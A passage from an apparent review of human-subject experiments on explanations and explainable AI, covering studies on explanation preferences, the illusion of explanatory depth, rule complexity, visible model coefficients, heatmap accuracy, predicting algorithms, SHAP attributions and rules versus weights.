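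After each rating, most participants then had to guess whether a new specimen would rise too. One group would learn whether it was a glenta, another whether it had the same photoreceptors, and another whether it needed to replenish its oxygen. They knew in advance which kind of clue they would get. The table gives the mean ratings.

| Clue for the second task | Formal | Mechanistic | Teleological |
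|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Cause | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |

Each kind of explanation scored about half a point higher on the nine-point scale with the matching task than it did on average with the other two tasks. By comparison, formal explanations scored over three points below the other kinds on average. But people who expected a clue about category rated mechanistic explanations just as highly as people who expected one about causes, so the effect for these explanations came from lower ratings by people who expected a clue about function.

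The differences might have arisen because the task led people to imagine different foils. Vasilyeva and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment by stating the foil. For example, they asked why a refrigerator lowers its temperature when food is about to go bad, "as opposed to not lowering" it. The 496 participants each played a museum assistant. Mechanistic and teleological explanations again scored higher with the matching task, but the result for formal explanations was not statistically significant. They excluded another 317 people for failing a memory check, so the finding applies to fairly attentive readers.

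A third experiment, with 246 people, tested whether the task merely draws attention to certain facts. Some participants played a guessing game in which feedback showed that either causes or functions led to better guesses. Their ratings of mechanistic explanations averaged 7.97 when causes were the better clue and 6.78 when functions were, while their ratings of teleological explanations hardly changed. Other participants played a game that made causes or functions stand out without making them useful for prediction, which had no significant effect on ratings. However, the difference between the two games was only marginally significant.

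These results are among the clearest on the observer's goal, and they suggest that the goal has a real but small effect on ratings. They provide little evidence about learning, because the participants had already read every fact the explanations cited. People also rated teleological explanations as highly as mechanistic ones. If people judge explanations of predictions the same way, a rejected applicant might be satisfied to hear that the bank refused her "to keep defaults low", which is a justification in Miller's sense, not an explanation.

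### What the listener already knows

In the conversational view that Miller takes from Hilton, a good explainer supplies whatever the listener is missing. *Attribution in Conversational Context* (Slugoski et al., 1993) tested whether people do this. An event usually has several necessary conditions, and the first experiment supported the idea that speakers cite as the cause the one that the person asking doesn't know about. The second experiment replicated this result, and speakers also changed their explanation of the same event when they believed that the person asking knew something different about it.

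A bank clerk who follows this pattern when explaining why Ann's loan application was refused would cite the late payment to a colleague who knows only about her low income, and the low income to a colleague who knows only about the late payment. Both answers are correct, but if the clerk swapped them, neither colleague would learn anything. A program that shows everyone the highest-scoring feature gives both colleagues the same answer, so at least one of them probably won't get the answer they need.

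Slugoski and colleagues contrasted their results with Harold Kelley's well-known theory that people identify causes by noticing what regularly occurs together with the effect. A purely statistical rule like this would give the same answer no matter who asked. They also expected some people to adapt to the listener more than others. Earlier work had predicted that "high self-monitors", who pay close attention to how they come across, would adapt most, but they were no more likely to adapt than anyone else, and if anything less. Adapting an explanation to the listener may therefore be an ordinary part of conversation and not require special social skill. However, the experiments concern what speakers say, and a speaker can be wrong about what the listener knows.

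### How well people think they understand

People also have to judge when they have understood enough to stop asking, and they often judge this badly. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named the problem the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that one can explain something in more detail than one really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested it:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
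2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (such as film plots) or procedures (such as how to cook pasta). The illusion is therefore more specific than general overconfidence. This may be because people notice at once when they can't name a capital city, but can use a zipper for years without having to explain how it works.

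Later studies have found the illusion in novice adults, expert adults and children. For example, Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in 48 children from each of three grades: kindergarten, second and fourth.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. English encourages this confusion because "How does this work?" can refer to either kind of knowledge. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker probably wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. People may have a functional mental model, as described earlier, but rate their understanding as if they had a structural one.

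A more recent essay, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, suggests that easy access to information makes the illusion worse, because people feel they know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI system. It also suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. Both suggestions are plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil's procedure tests neither, because its first ratings measure what people believe they know before they read any explanation. Later experiments have examined whether people who read AI explanations overrate their understanding. As a simple precaution, such experiments can borrow from the procedure by having people explain the model's behaviour in their own words before they rate how well they understand it.

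### When a preferred explanation goes with a false belief

These experiments mostly measure preferences, which would matter less if people preferred the explanations that taught them most. In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) review evidence of some connection between preference and learning. People find an explanation more satisfying when they think it supports useful learning, and seeking and judging explanations this way can help them learn. But Lombrozo and Liquin acknowledge that people's sense of what is useful is imperfect.

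One of Lombrozo's alien experiments shows how people can prefer an explanation that isn't accurate. In it, 108 students learned the disease frequencies by watching screens that showed 75 aliens for each disease and which of them had it, rather than by reading the figures. The students then chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. In the two conditions where the single disease was much less probable than the pair, about 7 per cent of the aliens had it. The table gives the students' average estimates of that figure.

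| Pair compared with single disease | Students who chose the single disease | Students who chose the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as probable | 19% | 8% |
| Ten times as probable | 29% | 10% |

The students who preferred the simple explanation greatly overestimated how common its cause was. Their estimates for that disease differed significantly from the other students' when Lombrozo analysed both conditions together, but not in the second condition alone. Their estimates for the other two diseases did not differ reliably from everyone else's, so they were not just bad at estimating. Lombrozo concludes that the choice of explanation probably distorted the estimates, since the overestimates appeared only where the simple explanation was improbable. This is an inference, because she did not assign the choices at random.

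Lombrozo could detect the error because she knew how many aliens had each disease. There is no correct answer when people complete a sentence beginning "If only..." or rate how good an explanation is. To test whether the explanation people prefer gives them a correct picture of a machine, experimenters need to know how the machine behaves and ask people to predict its behaviour.

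## Experiments that vary the complexity of the model or its explanation

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to follow. They told participants that a machine-learning system had studied some aliens and worked out what each one liked to eat. The explanation was a short list of rules, which participants believed came from the system. The researchers had written the rules themselves, so they knew exactly how the supposed system behaved.

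In one set of rules, roughly, an alien is sad if it is raining at the weekend, and a sad alien wants either spices or both vegetables and sweets. Participants saw the rules, a few facts about the alien and a recommended meal, and said whether the meal fitted the rules. Each question concerned a different alien, so nobody could answer from memory. Other participants answered equivalent questions about symptoms and medicines.

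Narayanan and colleagues varied the number of lines, the number of items in each line's outcome, and the number of lines that mentioned the same condition. They also varied the number of new concepts, such as "sad" in the example. Some rule sets gave each concept a name and its own line, while others repeated its definition wherever it applied. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran similar experiments but added forward simulation and a form of counterfactual simulation. The first study recruited 600 people online and kept 452, and the second recruited 900 and kept 367. Both excluded people mainly for failing the practice questions.

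The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Each cell has two figures because each study had a food version and a medicine version.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.2 and 1.0 |
| One more item in each outcome | 1.3 and 1.7 | 2.4 and 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 6.0 and 5.9 |
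| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 and 2.1 | 1.9 and 0.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 and −11.8 | −13.0 and −7.9 |

Only the last change and the number of new concepts had statistically significant effects in all four versions. Going from one new concept to five added 18 to 34 seconds, while repeating a condition in another line added only a second or two. Lage and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers had focused on reducing repetition, and suggest they pay more attention to length and new concepts.

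Both teams expected that naming concepts would save time, as abbreviations do, but people were faster when the rules spelled each concept out, possibly because with a named concept readers had to find two lines instead of one. The names also meant little. In one rule set, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy". Names that readers already understood might have helped, but neither study tested this.

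People liked complex rules less. In Narayanan and colleagues' study, each extra line lowered ratings on a ten-point scale by 0.17 points in one version and 0.19 in the other. In Lage and colleagues' study, each extra line raised difficulty ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and each new concept raised them by 0.18 or 0.25. But online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have disliked the complex questions because they took longer.

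These changes had little effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect, and Narayanan and colleagues found two small ones, both in the medicine version. Extra lines lowered accuracy, and extra concepts raised it, perhaps because they made people concentrate harder. These results don't show that people can follow rules of any length, because the longest lists had only about ten lines. Both studies also told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty was likely to show up as longer response times. When Lage and colleagues asked people to hurry in a pilot study, accuracy fell sharply. This supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's decision to include available time among the factors that might affect understanding.

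The type of question affected accuracy much more than the rules did. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer to a counterfactual question were about a fifth of the odds for forward simulation, even though the counterfactual questions were yes-or-no and so easier to guess. People probably had to work through the rules twice to answer them.

These studies measured how well people can work through an explanation while looking at it. They could not test whether people understood a model, because there was no model and the rules stayed on the screen.

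### Apartment prices with visible or hidden coefficients

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used real models and a more familiar subject, apartment prices. They registered their hypotheses before each of four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated prices with a model's help.

The experiment used two linear models trained on apartments sold on the Upper West Side of New York. One used only two features, adding \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. The other kept those two coefficients and included six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. After rounding to the nearest \$100,000, the two models predicted the same price for every ordinary apartment in the test.

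The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups worked with the two-feature model and two with the eight-feature model. In each pair, one group saw the coefficients and the other saw only the predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Since the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, any difference between them had to come from how the experimenters presented the model.

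After ten practice apartments, participants moved on to twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict ($u_m$), saw its actual prediction ($m$), and then estimated the sale price themselves ($u_a$). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues calculated

$$\text{simulation error}=|m-u_m| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{deviation}=|m-u_a|.$$

A low simulation error means the person can predict the model's output, and a low deviation means the person's own estimate is close to that output.

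People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients had the lowest simulation error, as expected. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Following it would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The group that saw the two-feature model's coefficients also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

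The group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices, and its price estimates were the furthest from the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both of the first two experiments. A person who sees all eight coefficients can calculate the model's prediction, but few people will do an eight-term sum in their heads for every apartment.

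The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. An extra bathroom is worth less in an apartment with only one bedroom, but neither model included this interaction between features. Both added the full \$350,000 for each bathroom, so they predicted far too high a price.

People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake in the price less than people who did not, even though the coefficients showed how much of the price came from the bathrooms. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For this apartment, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the model's, but it made the estimates less accurate.

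Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wondered whether New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. In the second experiment, they divided the prices by ten to bring them close to typical American prices, and recruited 750 new participants. The main results were the same.

### Why visible coefficients made the mistake harder to correct

In the first two experiments, someone whose own estimate would have been close to the model's anyway looked the same as someone who had followed the model. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, separated the two cases. Participants estimated every price before they heard about any model ($u_1$), then saw the model's prediction and gave a final estimate ($u_2$). The weight they gave to the model's advice is

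$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}.$$

The weight a person gives a model's prediction equals 1 if they adopt the model's figure and 0.5 if they move their own estimate halfway towards it. The visible two-feature model again had no more influence than the hidden eight-feature one. People also gave the hidden model's predictions about the same weight when they believed a human expert had made them.

A pilot study showed why people had to make all their first estimates before seeing the model. In the pilot, people estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who could see the model's two coefficients gave first estimates closer to its predictions than others did, probably because they had learned the formula from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves.

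In the third experiment, unlike the first two, visible coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the earlier results. The first was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen distract people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people had already looked at every apartment without those numbers. The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction while they made their final estimate. Those who had seen the coefficients had guessed the inflated price quite accurately, so they had a higher anchor.

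The fourth experiment removed this anchor by not asking for that guess. All 800 participants used the two-feature model. Half were told, in red text above each odd apartment, that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and were asked to take this into account.

Without the message, people again corrected the price less if they saw the coefficients, so the anchor cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, which directed people's attention to the layout, the two groups did not differ significantly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore concluded that overload was the likely cause.

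The evidence for overload is indirect. The message included advice on what to do as well as what to notice, so it could also have helped someone who had seen the odd layout but trusted the formula. A formula with two coefficients also contains little information. People may have found the inflated price more convincing because they could see how the model calculated it. Measuring where people looked, or asking them afterwards how many bedrooms the apartment had, would help decide between these explanations.

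Whatever the cause, showing people the coefficients of the two-feature model made them better at predicting its output and worse at correcting its mistakes. Testing only one of these abilities would have led to a misleading conclusion about whether the coefficients helped.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding a model's coefficients until someone asks for them. They do not recommend hiding coefficients from everyone. They designed the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms after noticing that the model's coefficient for bathrooms was very large. Their participants were lay people who wanted to price an apartment, and a data scientist looking for flaws in the model might have used the same display quite differently.

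### How much of the truth an explanation can leave out

If too much detail can do harm, a designer might shorten an explanation by leaving things out, or simplify it in ways that make it slightly false. In the music recommender study mentioned earlier, Kulesza and colleagues varied both the soundness and the completeness of explanations. A sound explanation contains nothing but the truth about the system, and a complete one contains the whole truth. If a lender refuses Ann because of her low income and her late payment together, "your income was too low" is sound but incomplete. Adding that her postcode counted against her, when the model never used it, would make the explanation unsound.

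More complete explanations helped people understand the recommender, and Lage and colleagues cite two other studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable than smaller ones. These findings seem to conflict with the poor results for the model with eight visible coefficients. One possible reason is that participants in the apartment experiments had to estimate a price, so learning how the model worked was useful to them only if it helped them do that. But Kulesza and colleagues' study was qualitative and covered one kind of system, so it can't establish how much detail is too much.

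Baer and colleagues tested how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops helping. They used the artificial time series mentioned earlier and a simulated AI, because they could only have estimated how correct an explanation was with a trained model. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines. Each line had either a peak that made the AI answer "Class A" or a valley that made it answer "Class B". The rest of the line was filled with random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the explanation to find the one that determined the AI's answer.

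The explanation was a heatmap over the line. In the fully correct version, it highlighted the stretch that determined the answer. In the other versions, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it covered that stretch. Even the correct heatmap showed only where to look, and participants had to work out that the answer depended on peaks and valleys. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Someone guessing would get half of those right on average.

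| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

People's predictions were clearly worse with heatmaps that were 70 per cent correct than with fully correct ones. The result at 85 per cent was inconclusive, because the true difference from fully correct heatmaps could plausibly have been anything from a drop of 15 percentage points to a small improvement. Predictions did not get significantly worse from 70 to 55 per cent. Baer and colleagues suggest that additional errors make no difference once correctness falls below a threshold. However, people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing, so their predictions had little room to get worse.

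Fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while many of the others did little better than chance. Nobody who saw heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct got more than 15 right. The less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

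Participants failed for more than one reason. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap. One wrote that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They had apparently not realised that they were supposed to look at the line underneath. Participants also judged their own success poorly. At 55 per cent correctness, 37 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they predicted at about the level of chance.

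A shifted heatmap is both unsound and incomplete, because it highlights a stretch that doesn't matter and misses part of the stretch that does. The experiment therefore cannot show which fault did more harm. It also had no group without a heatmap, so the inaccurate heatmaps may have misled people or may just have failed to help. The 70 per cent in this experiment refers to overlap, which is not the same as a score of 70 per cent on the tests researchers use to grade LIME or SHAP.

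### Predicting a complex model without an explanation

Nobody could read a complete explanation of a neural network with billions of parameters, but people may not need one to predict its output. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) claim that people can accurately predict an algorithm's behavior if and only if the algorithm is available, compact and aligned. They argue that complexity in itself does not prevent accurate prediction.

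An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking social media posts by the number of first-person pronouns is not available in this sense. The rule is easy to apply once someone knows it, but few people looking at a feed would think of counting words like "I".

An algorithm is compact if its behaviour fits a single concept, or several that people already think of as one. Popowski and colleagues invented an algorithm called "split quality" that isn't compact, because it combines two familiar concepts, writing quality and likes, in an unfamiliar way. It ranks posts either from best to worst written or from worst to best, depending on whether the post has more likes than the median.

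Here, "aligned" means that an algorithm applies the concept the same way the person does, and doesn't refer to human values. One algorithm in the study was supposed to rank posts by how caring they were. Caring is a single concept that people notice in posts, but the language model behind the algorithm scored posts too inaccurately to match people's own judgements.

Popowski and colleagues derived these criteria from three steps a person must take to form and use a mental model: recognise what the system responds to, combine this into an idea of how it behaves, and apply it to new cases. An algorithm that fails one criterion should block one of these steps.

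The experiment tested the theory with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms, with about 50 people for each. Participants saw political posts from Twitter/X that one algorithm had ranked very high or very low, but no explanation of how it worked. They then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 questions without it. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

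Five of the algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, by date, by severe toxicity, by how factual the post sounded and by how well written it was. The last two relied on scores from GPT-4o, a large language model, and the toxicity scores also came from a complex model. On average, people predicted these five correctly 85 per cent of the time and the other 20 correctly 54 per cent of the time. The least predictable of the five scored 79.6 per cent, while the most predictable of the other 20 scored 61.6 per cent. Meeting only one or two of the criteria had no detectable benefit.

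People found it easier to predict a language model's assessment of a post's writing than a simple count of pronouns. This is good evidence that a complicated model can be easier to predict than a simple one.

### Limits of the three criteria

It is less clear that the three criteria are the reason. Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves which algorithms met them, and although they gave a reason for each decision, some were debatable. For example, they considered people primed to notice how caring a political post is, but not how much it mentions time. They also describe ways to measure the criteria independently, which the study did not use. A researcher could measure availability by asking people to list the algorithms they think might have produced a feed, and alignment by comparing an algorithm's output with people's own ratings. Until someone measures the criteria this way, the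 theory is hard to test on a new algorithm, because a researcher could always explain a bad result by deciding afterwards that the algorithm was not available.

The questions were also easier than they might have been, because each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Someone who can tell a beautifully written post from a terrible one may not be able to predict how GPT-4o would rank two average posts. Restricting the feed to politics probably also made the differences easier to see.

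People can also predict an algorithm's output without knowing how it works. Many people who saw the feed sorted by likes thought that views, replies or retweets were involved too. This didn't lower their accuracy, because sorting by any of those gave the same answer to every question. Someone who thought that the writing-quality algorithm favoured the less toxic post would have been right in about 85 per cent of cases. Two people predicted the pronoun algorithm almost perfectly because they had noticed that posts of a certain age ranked lower. These people had learned a pattern in this set of posts, and their predictions would probably have failed on a different set.

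The theory concerns people who have to discover an algorithm's rule from its behaviour. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described a rule that matched the real one strongly or completely, and 125 of those 133 had seen one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. But the people whose description matched completely predicted 97.5 per cent of the rankings correctly. Most people had difficulty finding the rule rather than using it. If someone had told them that the feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns, they would probably have done very well. An explanation can therefore make up for a lack of availability, but it helps much less when an algorithm is not compact, and it cannot make an algorithm aligned.

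When people could not find the rule, they relied on their expectations about social media. In the groups whose algorithm did not use likes, views, replies or retweets, 44 per cent of participants thought it did. Some started with one feature and added others as their predictions failed, until they had a list such as date, views and whether the post mentioned Trump. They rarely said how the features combined, which made their theories hard to disprove and hard to use.

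### Computational and cognitive complexity

Popowski and colleagues distinguish computational complexity, which is how much work an algorithm does to produce its output, from cognitive complexity, which is how hard its behaviour is for a person to understand. Unlike computational complexity, cognitive complexity depends on what the observer knows as well as on the model. An expert chess player remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, whereas a beginner has to remember each piece separately. Similarly, an algorithm that selects posts allowed under American hate-speech law could be a single concept to a constitutional lawyer and a long list of exceptions to everyone else. The complexity factor on Tsang and colleagues' list is therefore not independent of the observer factor.

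Feature interactions can make a computationally simple model cognitively complex. The split-quality algorithm is an extreme example. If $q$ is the quality of a post's writing, the algorithm in effect gives the post a score of

$$s\times q,$$

where $s$ is 1 on one side of the median number of likes and −1 on the other. The rule takes one line to write, but the effect of good writing is positive for half of the posts and negative for the other half, and the two roughly cancel out. A person who checks one feature at a time will find no pattern. A feature-attribution method that averaged its scores over all the posts could miss it for the same reason.

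A familiar concept can also lead people to overlook the cases that matter most. The image classifier described earlier, which mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background, may seem to meet all three criteria. Someone who assumes that it recognises wolves will predict most of its outputs correctly, as long as most of the wolves are standing in snow and most of the huskies are not. She will be wrong about the husky in the snow, which is the kind of case a data scientist needs to know about to find the model's flaws. Popowski and colleagues accept that people often need to know something about a model's internal workings to predict its errors. Computational complexity still matters for that goal, even when the model's usual behaviour is easy to predict.

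## Experiments that vary the form of the explanation

Suppose a model predicts whether patients will recover, using only two facts about each one. $A$ is 1 if the patient takes a certain medicine and 0 otherwise, and $B$ is the same for another medicine. The model gives the patient a score of

$$f(A,B)=3A+2B-4AB$$

and predicts recovery if the score is at least 2. A patient on neither medicine scores 0, a patient on $A$ alone scores 3, and a patient on $B$ alone scores 2. A patient on both scores $3+2-4=1$, so the model predicts that she will not recover.

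Feature attribution would explain this prediction by giving each medicine a score. Shapley attribution, which SHAP uses, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a baseline case, here a patient on neither medicine. It then switches to the actual patient's features one at a time and records how much each switch changes the model's score. If $A$ comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and $B$ then lowers it to 1. If $B$ comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and $A$ then lowers it to 1. The method averages each feature's changes over all possible orders:

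$$\phi_A=\frac{3+(-1)}{2}=1,\qquad \phi_B=\frac{(-2)+2}{2}=0.$$

These scores add up to the patient's score of 1 when added to the baseline's 0. SHAP scores and the baseline always add up to the score being explained. The number of feature combinations to check doubles with every extra feature, so SHAP usually estimates the scores.

There is no mistake in this calculation, but a doctor who sees "$A$: +1, $B$: 0" will probably conclude that $B$ made no difference. In fact $B$ had two large effects, which cancelled out in the average. Taking the patient off $B$ alone would raise her score to 3 and flip the prediction. Taking her off $A$ alone would also flip it, although $A$ has a positive score. (Whether either change would help her recover is a question about medicine, not about the model.)

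The same prediction can be explained in other forms.

| Form | Explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | $A$: +1, $B$: 0 | How does her score divide between the medicines, compared with a patient on neither? |
| Rule | If a patient takes both medicines, the model predicts no recovery. | Which other patients get this prediction for the same reason? |
| Counterfactual | If she had not taken $B$, the model would have predicted recovery. | What change would alter the prediction? |
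| Contrast with a patient on $A$ only | She also takes $B$. | Why did the model predict recovery for the other patient but not for her? |

All four explanations are correct but incomplete. The rule doesn't cover patients who take only one medicine. The counterfactual gives one way to change the prediction but not the other, and a reader could wrongly infer that stopping both medicines would work too. The contrast depends on the patient chosen for comparison. If that patient took only $B$, the answer would be $A$. Attribution can also answer the contrastive question if the baseline is the patient on $A$ only, which gives scores of 0 for $A$ and −2 for $B$. A list of scores can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

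Tsang and colleagues object that LIME, SHAP and other popular methods score features only individually, not in groups. They define two features as interacting if no sum $g(A)+h(B)$ can reproduce the model. $A$ and $B$ interact here because adding $A$ changes the score by +3 for a patient who is not on $B$ and by −1 for a patient who is. One remedy is to score the pair separately, giving $A$ 3, $B$ 2 and the combination −4. A reader could work out all four patients' scores from this list. But ten features form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of all sizes, so a designer has to choose which groups to report.

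### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations of different forms help people predict a model. One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** gave weights to the five features that mattered most near the case in question.
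- **Anchor** gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
- **Prototype** gave a similar known case and the features that made it similar.
- **Decision boundary** gave a series of small changes that ended in the opposite prediction.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. For forward simulation, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated the test. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case and the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version. They then did this again with an explanation of the original case.

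This design avoids several problems with simulation tests. None of the explanations were for cases in the questions, so they could not reveal the answers. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so people could not do well by guessing the true label. Each person also took a first test without explanations, as a baseline. The average score on it was between 63 and 71 per cent, depending on the data and the test.

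The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had explanations. The two data columns and the two test columns group the same answers differently.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
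| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on income records and Prototype's on counterfactual simulation, were statistically significant. If no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of the 20 to reach significance by chance. The margins of error were also wide, roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so some of the other methods may help too. Prototype's result is harder to interpret because Prototype is itself a neural network, not an explanation added to an existing one. People in that group were presumably predicting the outputs of a different model from everyone else.

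In one case, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this prediction. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed, the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help people predict the model's output for the altered review. LIME did no better, because it gave tiny weights to the three words that changed. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

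Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both kinds of data. But people who rated an explanation higher were not detectably more likely to answer the accompanying question correctly. For film reviews, each extra point on the scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

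### Rules against weights

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether rules or weights are easier to understand. Some found an advantage for Anchor's rules or for decision trees, while Hase and Bansal's results favoured LIME's weights. *Rules or Weights?* compared the two forms in a larger experiment with 340 people and over 27,000 trials.

The researchers trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six attributes for each. They built two simple imitations of each network, a linear model and a decision tree. Participants saw the linear model as a list of weights and the tree as a diagram of rules. Each imitation agreed with its network on 90 per cent of the test cases. Some participants saw only weights, some saw only rules, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random on each trial. In some trials the researchers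 hid the explanation, so participants had to rely on memory.

In forward simulation, people with rules did much better when they could see them. On mushrooms, their accuracy was 79 per cent with the tree visible and 64 per cent with it hidden; on wine, it was 75 and 64 per cent. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. As a result, people with weights did better than people with rules on wine when the explanations were hidden (72 per cent against 64), while people with rules did better on mushrooms when the explanations were visible (79 per cent against 66). The paper attributes the mushroom result to the smaller tree and to the less linear relationship between a mushroom's attributes and the network's output. Unlike a list of weights, a tree can represent a feature that matters only above a certain threshold.

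The paper also concludes that people internalise weights more easily than rules. This is plausible, but everyone in the experiment saw explanations at some point and received feedback on their forward predictions. People in the weights group may have learned mostly from the feedback and paid little attention to the weights. If so, hiding the weights would also have made no difference.

In counterfactual simulation, people chose one attribute and changed its value to try to flip the network's output. On wine, they succeeded 44 per cent of the time with weights and 27 per cent with rules. On mushrooms, there was no significant difference. These scores are lower than those for forward simulation, where guessing gets half of the questions right, so the two are not directly comparable. Some failures were also due to the explanation itself, because the wine tree's thresholds did not match the points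 where the network's output changed. A person could move a wine across a threshold, as the tree implied, and still not flip the output.

### How people used the rules and weights

Before the main experiment, the researchers had asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. They identified seven strategies.

| Test | Explanation | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiply the weights by the attribute values and add them up roughly |
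| Forward | Weights | Remember which way each attribute pushes, and look at whether its value is high or low |
| Forward | Rules | Follow the branches of the tree |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculate how far one attribute must move to flip the total |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Pick an attribute that seems influential and move it by feel |
| Counterfactual | Rules | Move an attribute across one of the tree's thresholds |
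| Counterfactual | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier trial |

For example, one student saw that the total was 290 and the weight for a mushroom's height was 90, and worked out that the height had to fall by a little over 3.

The researchers then built a computer model of a person who uses these strategies, called CoXAM. It stores each weight, and each part of a tree, as a separate memory with an activation of

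$$\ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Big)-m+\text{noise},$$

where $t_j$ is the time since the person used that memory for the $j$th time and $m$ counts how many details fail to match what they are trying to recall. The person recalls the memory if its activation is above a threshold, so memories they have used often and recently come back more easily.

Rules are hard to remember partly because a person needs every part to follow them. To follow a two-level tree from memory, a person must recall an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, and then the final label. If they had a 90 per cent chance of recalling each of these seven things, and the chances were independent, they would recall all seven only about 48 per cent of the time. When an explanation instead gives a weight for each attribute, someone who forgets one weight can still use the others.

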